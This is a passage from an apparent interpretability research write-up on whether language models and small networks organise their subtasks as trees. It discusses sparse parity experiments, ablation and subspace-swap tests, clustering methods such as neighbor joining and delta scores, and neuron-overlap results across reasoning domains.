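5. Repeat the test on subtasks with no relations and on the layer-pairs version, where the right result is no tree.

Four subtasks are too few to test a measure. They can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a meaningless measure would give the right pairs by chance a third of the time. A binary tree with four steps has 16 subtasks and 120 pairs, of which 8 are at distance 1, 16 at distance 2, 32 at distance 3 and 64 at distance 4.

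A measure that separates the two main branches perfectly but treats all pairs within a branch alike would still have a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true distances, even though it misses every lower level of the tree, so it is important to also report the average measured distance at each true distance. Because the 120 pairs come from one network and have subtasks in common, consistent results across seeds are better evidence than a small *p*-value from one seed.

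### What each measure should find

Suppose the network reuses the first step, so that one group of early neurons computes *p* and *q* for both 00 and 01, and separate later neurons combine them for each subtask. The measures should then give a different result for the pair 00 and 01, which share the first step, than for the pair 00 and 10, which don't.

| Measure | 00 and 01 | 00 and 10 | What could hide the difference |
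|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | More similar in early layers | Less similar | The network computes all four parities on every input |
| Active units | More overlap in early layers | Less overlap | The same |
| Output gradients | Large for the same early weights | Large for different weights | Opposite signs cancel |
| Circuit overlap | Early units in common | Few units in common | One neuron works for both branches |
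| Cross-task ablation | Ablating either circuit damages the other subtask | Little damage | The same |
| Cross-task faithfulness | Low | Low | Nothing, because both should be low |
| Transfer | Practice on one speeds up learning the other | Less benefit | Any practice makes training easier |

Comparing activations could fail to reveal the tree because every input contains all eight task bits. The network might compute *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* every time and use the control bits only afterwards to select which results to combine. Early activations would then be about equally similar for all six pairs of subtasks, although only 00 and 01 depend on *p* and *q*. Ablating the neurons for *p* and *q* would still reveal the tree, since it would damage those two subtasks and leave the others intact. The same problem would arise in a language model if all its circuits ran on every input.

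Two measures can give different trees and both be correct, as the faithfulness row shows. The circuit for 00 contains the first step of 01 but not the second, so it can't do 01 by itself. If each step takes four neurons, the two circuits share 4 of their 12 neurons, for a Jaccard index of 0.33, while faithfulness between them is near zero.

No published study seems to compare these families of measures on tasks inside one network with a known task tree. The nearest tests compare separately trained networks. The *ReSi* benchmark from Klabunde and colleagues covers 14 network designs and seven datasets, with ten seeds each. Some of its tests use each measure to score all 45 pairs of networks in a group, then compute the rank correlation between those scores and a known difference, such as in accuracy. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses this benchmark and a second one, also to compare whole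 networks, and notes that a measure's performance depends heavily on the task. The same rank-correlation test would work for pairs of tasks, but the existing rankings don't show which measure would do best.

### Skills that use the same neurons

Detailed results already exist for one artificial dataset with built-in relations, although they come from a study with a different aim. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied when a developer can train or extract a network that does only one narrow thing. They introduced compositional multitask sparse parity. Unlike the original, it gives each subtask its own task bits and allows several control bits to be on at once. The answer is the parity of all the task bits belonging to the subtasks whose control bits are on. An input is atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are.

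The composite of four atomic subtasks of four bits each requires the parity of 16 bits. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite when the training data included the atomic subtasks, but none of the 40 did when the data contained only the composite. A plausible explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four atomic parities and the second combines them.

Results from networks with only one hidden layer complicate this apparently strong evidence of reuse. These networks have no second hidden layer in which to combine the subtasks' results, yet 19 of 40 still learned the composite when the atomic subtasks were in the data, though more slowly. Michaud and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit of broad training doesn't come from combining early results in later layers. A transfer distance would therefore put the atomic subtasks close to the composite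 even in a network that can't reuse them in this way.

The most relevant experiment for task trees used six atomic subtasks, numbered 0 to 5, and two composites, {0,1,2} and {3,4,5}. The data thus contain two separate trees with no task bits in common. The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on all eight subtasks and gave every neuron an ablation score for each one:

ablation score = size of the change in average loss when the neuron is removed

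Some neurons scored high on most subtasks, including subtasks from different trees. Counting shared neurons would therefore make the two trees look more similar than we would expect from their formulas.

A pruning experiment gave a similar result. The researchers removed as many of the lowest-scoring neurons for {0,1,2} as they could while still being able to restore that composite with 1,000 steps of further training. A network can't learn a composite from nothing in 1,000 steps, so some of the machinery for {0,1,2} must have survived. The researchers could often also recover part of the performance on {3,4,5}, which they had not tried to keep.

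The amount of entanglement varied greatly with the seed. Pruning for {0,1,2} permanently removed {3,4,5} in some networks but not in others trained on the same data. An average over seeds would hide this variation, so it is better to compare each measure's results with the outcome of pruning in the same network.

These results don't establish that the two trees share an operation, because one neuron can carry two unrelated parities, and ablating it then damages both trees. Such networks would be a good test for measures based on directions or parts of the weights, which should separate the trees where a count of whole neurons doesn't. Michaud and colleagues didn't compare these measures.

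Further training on {0,1,2} alone, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero, did separate the skills. Afterwards the connections were sparse, and no level of pruning recovered {3,4,5}. A network like this is easier to measure, but ordinary language models haven't had such training, so a measure that works only after the penalty would probably fail on them.

### A tree in the data but perhaps not in the network

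So far, the true distances have come from the formulas that generate the answers. But a network can learn to compute the right answers in a different way, and its task tree may then differ from the one the formulas give.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, provide evidence that this might happen. Their dataset, Hierarchical Sparse Parity, is a forest of subtasks. Each subtask has its own local parity of two bits. For a root, the answer is that parity. Every other subtask combines its local parity with its parent's answer:

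child's answer = NAND(parent's answer, child's local parity)

NAND is 0 if both values are 1, and 1 otherwise. The researchers chose it because the order of the steps matters. If they had used another parity, a child would be a parity of four bits, and nothing would show which two came from the parent. The network receives the bits, a label for the subtask and the right answer, but no information about the forest.

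One experiment used only roots and their children and varied how often the training data included questions about each. A subtask counted as learned once its score on new inputs stayed above 0.8 for five evaluations. The table pools the 96 children in three networks.

| How often the data ask about a child, compared with a parent | Children learned before their parent |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
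| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

The rows use the same formulas and differ only in the frequencies, and every network eventually learned all its subtasks. Minniti and colleagues take the first row as consistent with a network that builds children on their parents, and the last with one that learns children by a direct shortcut. The neurons in the shortcut network might, for example, detect combinations of the four relevant bits without first computing the parent's answer.

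If the network takes the shortcut, a measure that finds no special relation between parent and child is right. A researcher who scored the measure against the forest defined by the formulas in the data would wrongly reject it.

The order in which a network learns a parent and child task can't show whether it shares computation between them. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task began to improve quickly only after the network had finished learning the common one, as we would expect if the common task were a prerequisite. A network may therefore learn the parent first even if it uses separate mechanisms for the two tasks. It may also learn the child first and still share computation, because it can compute the parent's parity as part of the child task and later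 reuse it for the parent task.

Even a loss that falls in steps is ambiguous evidence of what a network computes internally. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each the NAND of a private parity and one shared with other tasks. If the network has learned only one of the two parities, its best possible loss is half a bit. When that parity is 0, which is half the time, the answer must be 1. Otherwise the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the loss is one bit. For one task, the loss fell to about half a bit once the network had learned the private parity, by step 750, and the network first answered perfectly at step 11,400. They caution that this doesn't establish that the network computes the two parities separately.

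### Using interventions to find the network's own tree

A subspace swap can test directly whether a child task uses its parent's result. The researcher finds the directions that carry the answer on the parent task. They then take a child input where the parent's answer is 1 and replace the values along those directions with the values from an input where the parent's answer is 0.

| Child's local parity | Answer before the swap | After the swap, if the child uses the parent's result | After the swap, if it doesn't |
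|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the child uses the parent's result, the swap should change the answer in the first row but not in the second. This test is more specific than ablation, because a swap that merely disrupted the network would presumably cause errors in both rows.

If nothing changes in either row, repeating the swap in several layers at once would help distinguish a separate mechanism from a second copy of the parent's result. The researcher must also check that the same swap changes the answer on the parent task. If it doesn't, they have found the wrong directions.

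The protocol therefore needs another step before the correlations. For each network, the researcher uses swaps to find out which steps the subtasks actually share, and scores the measures against that result as well as against the formulas. Networks trained at frequency ratios of 1.1 and 5 would make a particularly good pair. If swaps show reuse in the first and not in the second, a good measure should put parents close to their children only in the first. This comparison somewhat favors cross-task ablation, which also intervenes on activations. But the two tests differ, because the swap requires knowing the formula and predicts individual answers.

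### Why a network might learn a tree

As part of its motivation, *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* also cites a mathematical argument for expecting trees. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied two-layer linear networks, like those that Braun, Grant and Saxe analysed. The networks learn the properties of items such as animals and plants.

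One example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a version with seven properties, all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits this table of items and properties into separate patterns. Each pattern has a strength *s*, its singular value. If every pattern starts at a small strength ε, the time to learn it is about

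time with two layers = (1/*s*) × ln(*s*/ε)

time with one layer = ln(*s*/ε)

in units that depend on the learning rate. With ε = 0.001, this gives:

| Pattern | Strength | Time with two layers | Time with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals and plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Bird and fish | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Tree and flower | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

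A two-layer network learns the broad distinction well before the fine ones, while a one-layer network learns them all at about the same time. Saxe and colleagues prove that this happens for hierarchical data in general, because broader distinctions account for more of the data and so have larger singular values.

The hidden activations follow the same order. At time 2.5, the pattern that separates animals from plants has reached about 77% of its full strength, but the one that separates bird from fish has reached only 13%. The squared distance between the activations for the canary and the salmon is then 0.26, compared with 1.46 for the canary and the oak. After training, the two distances are 2 and 2.73, so a tree built from activations would have the right branches. The contrast is weaker than in the properties themselves, where the distances are 2 and 4.

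This supports the idea of a task tree in a limited way. It explains how a network could first learn a common trunk and then divide it into branches, without being designed to. It would also predict that trees from successive checkpoints gain branches starting with the broadest divisions. But the theory concerns inputs with similar properties, not tasks with common operations, and the tree comes from the data. When Saxe and colleagues applied the same mathematics to data arranged in a ring or a grid, the network learned a ring or a grid. A network can also learn distinctions that cut across the branches of a tree, such as male and female.

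The networks also have to start from small weights. When two networks started from large ones, they learned the same outputs but different similarities between items. A network can also learn narrow categories before broad distinctions, if the narrow categories differ enough from one another to have the larger singular values.

The linear assumption is the most serious limit for the tasks in this section. The theory depends on correlations between inputs and outputs, and no single bit has any correlation with a parity that includes other random bits. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 is 1 half the time, whether bit 1 is on or off. A linear network trained on Hierarchical Sparse Parity could therefore learn only the average answer to each subtask. Saxe and colleagues say their model can't capture computations that depend on context, and choosing an operation according to a control bit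 is one of these. They also show that a nonlinear network from earlier work separated animals from plants before it separated birds from fish, so the order isn't confined to linear networks. But that network, too, learned the properties of items, where the hierarchy is already visible in the correlations.

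## Building a task tree and judging it

A standard clustering program turns any table of distances into a tree, even if the distances are random, so getting a tree is not evidence that a network's tasks form a hierarchy. The researcher has to check whether the distances have the structure of a tree, and whether the same branches appear with other inputs, other tasks and other networks.

### Average linkage

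The simplest common method is average linkage. It starts with every task in a cluster of its own and repeats three steps until only one cluster is left:

1. Find the two closest clusters.
2. Join them at a height equal to the distance between them.
3. Set the distance from the new cluster to each other cluster to the average over all pairs with one task from each.

The four-task example from the section on circuit overlap has two arithmetic tasks, A and B, and two agreement tasks, C and D. Subtracting their Jaccard indices from 1 gives a distance of 0.5 within each pair and 0.8 across pairs. Average linkage joins A with B at a height of 0.5, C with D at 0.5, and the two pairs at 0.8. The height at which any two tasks join equals the distance between them, so the tree fits the distances perfectly.

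This kind of tree can fit perfectly only if the distances are ultrametric, meaning that among any three tasks the two largest distances are equal. Tasks A, B and C meet this condition because their distances are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The condition also requires A and B to be equally far from any given task outside their pair, and a difference in circuit size alone can break it.

### Neighbor joining

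Suppose B and D have 20 private units each instead of two, and everything else stays the same. Let the distance between two tasks be the number of units that only one of them uses. The distance is then 8 between A and C and 22 between A and B. Average linkage joins A with C first because both have small circuits, although A shares four units with B and only two with C. Jaccard distances lead to the same mistake, since they are 0.80 for A and C and 0.85 for A and B.

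Neighbor joining, a method that biologists use to build evolutionary trees, corrects for tasks that are far from everything. For *n* tasks, it gives each pair a score:

score(A, B) = distance(A, B) − (A's total distance to all other tasks + B's total distance to all other tasks) / (*n* − 2)

The algorithm joins the pair of tasks with the lowest score and replaces them with a single point. The point's distance to each remaining task is the average of the two joined tasks' distances to it. The algorithm then recomputes the scores and repeats until three points are left.

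| Pair | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 22 | −52 |
| C and D | 22 | −52 |
| A and C | 8 | −48 |
| A and D | 26 | −48 |
| B and C | 26 | −48 |
| B and D | 44 | −48 |

Neighbor joining therefore recovers the right pairs. The branches to A and C have length 2 and those to B and D have length 20, matching each task's number of private units. The middle branch has length 4 because only A and B share two of the units and only C and D share another two. The distance between any two tasks is the sum of the branch lengths between them, such as 2 + 4 + 20 = 26 for A and D.

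*Why neighbor-joining works* (Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter) calls distances that add up this way a tree metric. Neighbor joining always finds the right tree for a tree metric, but average linkage is guaranteed to do so only if the distances are also ultrametric.

A neighbor-joining tree can separate arithmetic from agreement, but it has no root. To place one, a researcher can add a task that should share little computation with the others, such as repeating random tokens, and put the root where that task joins the tree. Counting unshared units also leaves out the units that all four tasks use, so the number of those units has to be reported separately.

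Measured distances always contain errors. A theorem that Mihaescu and colleagues cite guarantees the right branches if every distance is off by less than half the length of the shortest internal branch. In the original four-task example, the internal branch has length 0.3, so the branches will be right if every error is below 0.15. According to *A 'stochastic safety radius' for distance-based tree reconstruction* (2014), no distance-based method can guarantee the right branches with a higher error limit. The paper also describes this limit as a poor guide to accuracy in practice, because methods with the same limit can perform very differently.

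Neighbor joining often does better than the guarantee. In an example with five items, Mihaescu and colleagues change one distance from 6 to 3, an error six times the limit, and the method still finds the right tree. They also prove that it recovers every branch longer than four times the largest error. For instance, if no distance is off by more than 0.05, it recovers every branch longer than 0.2, even if it gets shorter ones wrong.

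### Testing whether a tree fits

The four-point condition directly tests whether the distances between tasks form a tree metric. There are three ways to split any four tasks into two pairs. For each split, the researcher adds the distances within the two pairs. In a tree metric, the two largest sums are equal, and the smallest sum comes from the pairs that the tree groups together.

Let B be sums written in words, and let D be verb agreement in sentences with number words, such as "the three dogs run". Each task again starts with six units, but now we replace one private unit in each of B and D with a common unit for reading number words. B and D then share three of the nine units they use in total, so their distance falls from 0.8 to 0.67. The other distances stay the same.

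| Sum of distances | Original tasks | With the common reading unit |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, plus C to D | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A to C, plus B to D | 1.6 | 1.47 |
| A to D, plus B to C | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The two largest sums now differ, so no tree can reproduce the distances. Average linkage still produces the same branches and only lowers the top join from 0.8 to 0.77. Neighbor joining also keeps the same pairs, because the change of 0.13 is within the limit of 0.15. Neither tree shows that B and D share a reading step.

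The delta score measures how badly four tasks fail the condition. *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* uses it to test whether simulated dialects have a tree-like history:

delta = (largest sum − middle sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

The score is 0 for a perfect tree and can't exceed 1. It would average 0.5 if the distances were independent random draws from a symmetric distribution. With the common reading unit, the score is 0.13/0.6, or about 0.22. For more than four tasks, the researcher averages the score over every set of four.

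Another common check is the cophenetic correlation, which is the correlation between the original distances and the heights at which the tree joins each pair. The table compares the two checks, using average linkage for the correlation. The last row shows the two-by-two design, in which each side of the square has length 1 and each diagonal has length 2.

| Distances | Cophenetic correlation | Delta score |
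|---|---|---|
| Original four tasks | 1 | 0 |
| B and D share a reading unit | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| B and D have 20 private units each (unit counts) | 0.76 | 0 |
| Operation and format contribute equally | 0.50 | 1 |

The shared reading step is not apparent from the high correlation of 0.94. The correlation in the third row is only 0.76 because average linkage produced the wrong tree, even though another tree would fit those distances perfectly. The cophenetic correlation therefore tests how well one particular tree fits, while the delta score tests whether any tree would fit.

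The choice of distance also affects the delta score. Using the Jaccard index instead of unit counts raises the score in the third row from 0 to 0.61, although the units are still perfectly nested. The score rises because the circuits differ in size, which limits how high the index can be. A high score from the Jaccard index is therefore worth checking against unit counts before concluding that the tasks don't form a tree.

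There is no agreed cutoff for a good score. *The treeness of the tree of historical trees of life* calls 0.26 moderate treeness, and the dialect study notes that no known statistical test compares two delta scores effectively. A researcher can instead simulate trees with the same number of tasks and similar measurement noise, and see what scores they produce.

Delta scores are also unreliable when all the tasks are about equally far apart. The three sums are then nearly equal, so slight noise can produce a score near 0.5, even though a tree with every task branching directly off the trunk would fit well. This is a particular risk with neuron circuits, which barely overlap. By contrast, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds that logical expressions and indirect object identification have identical component circuits in the Gemma 2 models, so no tree built from those circuits could separate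 the two tasks.

Q-residuals help with nearly equal distances because they use the squared gap between the two largest sums, without dividing by the range. *Computational analysis reveals historical trajectory of East Polynesian lunar calendars* computes both Q-residuals and delta scores before drawing a tree, and reports them separately for each of 48 lists of the nights of the moon. Some lists have delta scores near 0.21 and others near 0.31. Scoring each task separately would similarly show which ones fit a task tree badly.

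### Whether the branches are stable

Resampling the inputs shows whether a branch depends on the particular examples. If each task has 200 inputs, the researcher draws 200 at random with replacement, recomputes the distances and rebuilds the tree. After 100 repetitions, a branch that appeared 95 times has 95% support. If a task has several templates, resampling whole templates is better because inputs with the same template are not independent.

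Branches can have high support even when a tree is the wrong model. No tree fits the tasks with a common reading unit, but with enough data, every resample of them would produce the same branches.

Biologists often measure support for a branch of an evolutionary tree by resampling the characters that differ between species, such as the features of a fossil stem. *The fossil Osmundales (Royal Ferns)* interprets this support, in the ideal case, as roughly the share of characters that favour the branch. The equivalent for a task tree would be to resample neurons or attention heads. But many neurons may belong to one mechanism, and treating them as independent evidence would then overstate the support.

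Removing tasks tests whether a branch depends on the researcher's choice of tasks. Average linkage gives every task equal weight, so ten versions of addition would count ten times in the distance from arithmetic to everything else. Dropping a few tasks at a time, and keeping only one from each set of close variants, would show whether the higher branches remain.

Kisako and colleagues tested whether the same tree appears in different networks. They scored each of their ten circuits on every task, then clustered the circuits by their scores using Ward's method, which at each step merges the two clusters that least increase the variation within clusters. They cut each tree into between two and six clusters and compared the five models using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Its mean over the ten pairs of models was between 0.45 and 0.63,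 depending on the number of clusters.

Agreement between models was more uneven for the full trees. The heights at which two models' trees join the same tasks had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 among Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but only 0.45 to 0.59 between Llama-3.1-8B and the other three. A tree from one model is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

In the trees, the task of naming which part of a sum to calculate first didn't consistently cluster with either the arithmetic or the language tasks. It sometimes clustered with a task about sentence structure, although neither task's circuit did well on the other task. This can happen because Kisako and colleagues clustered circuits by their whole lists of scores, which groups two circuits together if they succeed and fail on the same tasks. Clustering them by how well each circuit does on the other's task would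 avoid this.

### Where to cut the tree

Many studies report groups of tasks rather than the whole tree, so they have to choose where to cut it. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* uses the silhouette score, which compares a task's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (distance to nearest other cluster − distance to own cluster) / the larger of the two

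In the original four-task example, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8, or 0.38, for every task. For the 22 tasks in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, the average score peaks sharply at two clusters and has a broad plateau around five. The paper reports five because that is the finest division that remains stable in all nine models.

The five groups necessarily fit inside the two larger ones because both divisions come from cutting the same tree, so the nesting isn't evidence of a hierarchy. A better test would be to cluster the tasks within each large group again, using new inputs, and check whether the smaller groups reappear.

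A single cut also forces every task into a group, even though "unassigned" may be the most accurate result for a task with no settled place in the tree. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) clusters interventions for different concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using average linkage on distances based on the Jaccard index. It avoids forced grouping by cutting different branches at different heights and leaving some concepts unassigned.

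### When tasks share units across branches

A tree can't represent the reading unit that B and D share, because B and D belong to different branches. This kind of reuse is probably common in language models. Feldhus and colleagues, for example, found that sentence similarity circuits grouped by answer format in the final layers but not in the middle ones. Building a separate tree for each range of layers can sometimes resolve such a conflict, but not if both kinds of sharing occur in the same layers.

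One alternative is Neighbor-Net, a method related to neighbor joining that produces a network diagram, with a box where the distances support two incompatible divisions. For the tasks with a common reading unit, one side of the box has length 0.3 and separates arithmetic from agreement. The other side has length 0.07 and separates the tasks with number words from those without. With branches of length 0.25 to A and C and 0.18 to B and D, the diagram reproduces all six distances.

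*How oral traditions develop* applies Neighbor-Net to recorded versions of a folk tale from the Andes. The resulting diagram shows four groups, but boxes at the base of each group indicate conflicting divisions, and the groups form part of a star shape with little evidence that they developed together. The paper concludes that a family tree would describe the versions poorly. Tasks could likewise form clear clusters without any hierarchy above them.

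Another alternative is to let clusters overlap, so that a task can belong to several. Each cluster is a set of tasks that share some units.

| Cluster | Units | Possible in a tree with A and B on one branch, C and D on the other |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 2 | Yes |
| A and B | 2 | Yes |
| C and D | 2 | Yes |
| B and D | 1 | No |

The number of units two tasks share is the total size of the clusters that contain both. B and D share 2 + 1 = 3 units, and A and B share 2 + 2 = 4. When the circuits are sets of units, the researcher can build this table directly by listing which tasks use each unit. A tree is a good summary if nearly all the units belong to clusters that the tree allows.

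Overlapping clusters are easier to test than boxes because each cluster is a list of units that we can ablate. If ablating the unit that only B and D share damages those two tasks and leaves A and C intact, the conflict with the tree is real.

Networks and overlapping clusters will almost always fit better than a tree because they are more flexible. A tree of four tasks has five branch lengths to fit six distances, but a network has six lengths, so its exact fit is not evidence for the network. With 46 tasks, a tree has at most 89 branches, while Neighbor-Net can use up to 1,035 divisions, the same as the number of distances. The extra divisions may represent noise, as *Genome BLAST distance phylogenies inferred from whole plastid and whole mitochondrion genome* points out for evolutionary networks.

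To compare the models fairly, the researcher can fit each one to distances from half of the inputs and test how well it predicts distances from the other half. A network should do better only if the conflicts recur in both halves. A simpler model, in which operation and format each add a fixed distance, is also worth including because it would fit a two-by-two design with fewer parameters than a network. If a tree predicts the new distances nearly as well as the alternatives, the tree and a list of the few units shared across its branches are the more useful description.

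### Four domains in six large models

Han and colleagues ran the broadest test of task structure among the circuit studies here. They tested whether six language models, with 24 to 123 billion weights each, separate language from several kinds of reasoning, as the human brain largely does.

Of their 46 tasks, 8 test language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 physical reasoning and 9 social reasoning. They included a task for a model only if the model got both halves right in at least 60% of the minimal pairs, compared with 25% by chance. They scored MLP neurons with attribution patching at the last token of the prompt. For each task, they kept the neurons that most favoured the right answer, up to a limit of 0.1% of the total (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model).

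They also ablated each task's neurons and tested the network on every other task, which gave 2,070 combinations. The table shows the average overlap (Jaccard index) and the average loss of accuracy (percentage points).

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
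| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

In every model, tasks from the same domain overlapped 3.5 to 5.9 times as much as tasks from different domains. The ranking of task pairs by overlap was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. The ablation results were weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant.

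The size of the damage depends on the type of ablation. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on the altered input, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they used average activations instead in Qwen2.5-32B, the damage within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points. The contrast between domains remained, so the 25.9 points are better evidence of a division between them than of how much each task depends on the neurons.

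To test the division without using the domain labels, the researchers linked each task to the five tasks it overlapped with most. They then built a tree using average linkage and cut it into four clusters. The adjusted Rand index between these clusters and the four domains was 0.78.

### Controls for data and wording

The clusters could come from the datasets instead of the models' computation, so the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. It got both halves right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% to 9% of the pairs for the three kinds of reasoning. The reasoning scores are below chance because the model usually preferred the same answer for both halves of a pair.

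GPT-2 still had 2.67 times as much overlap within domains as across them. Relative to the variation between pairs of tasks, the difference was about half as large as in the weakest of the six large models. When the researchers excluded the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57, which was borderline statistically significant. They conclude that the division among kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can do the tasks.

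They also clustered the tasks by the wording of their prompts. Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole prompt as a list of numbers, gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. Averages of word embeddings gave 0.36, word counts gave 0.12, and Qwen2.5-32B's own input embeddings gave 0.04, all well below 0.78. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for each kind of prompt similarity, though the effect was smallest when they controlled for sentence-embedding similarity.

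These controls make it unlikely that vocabulary alone produced the clusters, but they don't fully rule out shared prompt formats as a cause. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, which gives two labelled examples and asks for the label of a third case. The altered prompt replaces only the third case. The neurons that stand out may therefore be those that match a new case to one of two labels, whether the question is about floating or melting. Results from GPT-2 can't settle this, because a model that can't use the examples won't have neurons for doing so.

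Three of the social tasks also use two labelled examples. Comparing how much these three overlap with the seven physical tasks and with the other six social tasks would help separate the effect of format from the effect of subject. Physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains, 4.7%, which a shared format could explain, though there could be other causes.

### A partition or a hierarchy

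Han and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at four, so they tested a partition rather than a hierarchy. Four groups with no structure within or between them could give the same adjusted Rand index. They also kept only each task's five strongest links, which discards most of the overlap between domains. That overlap is needed to tell whether, for example, physical reasoning is closer to social reasoning than to language.

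The domains also share more neurons than the word "modular" suggests. At this cutoff, chance overlap is about 0.05%, so the average overlap of 3.0% between domains is roughly 60 times chance. Two circuits of 2,000 neurons each would share about 2 neurons by chance, 117 at the average overlap between domains and 457 at the average within a domain. The neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers, which raises the chance level, but even if they all came from a tenth of the network, chance overlap would be only about 0.5%. A task tree should therefore include a common trunk. The trunk may be larger than these overlaps indicate, because minimal pairs leave out some of the shared computation.

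How large the trunk looks depends on the cutoff:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The domains look like nearly separate branches with the smallest circuits and like small variations on a common core with the largest. The gap between the two kinds of overlap also shrinks, from about 10 percentage points to 4. In a tree built from these averages, with all four domains equally far apart, each domain's branch would be about 0.05 long for the smallest circuits and 0.02 for the largest. Errors of only 0.01 could then exceed the guaranteed limit for the largest circuits.

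The arithmetic tasks would be a good place to look for a hierarchy within a domain. Eight of the nine differ in three ways: they use addition and subtraction or multiplication and division, two numbers or three, and symbols or words. If the network groups them first by operation and then by format, the four-point condition should hold approximately. If each difference contributes independently, the distances would match those between the corners of a cube, and a clustering program would have to split the tasks by one of the three differences first.
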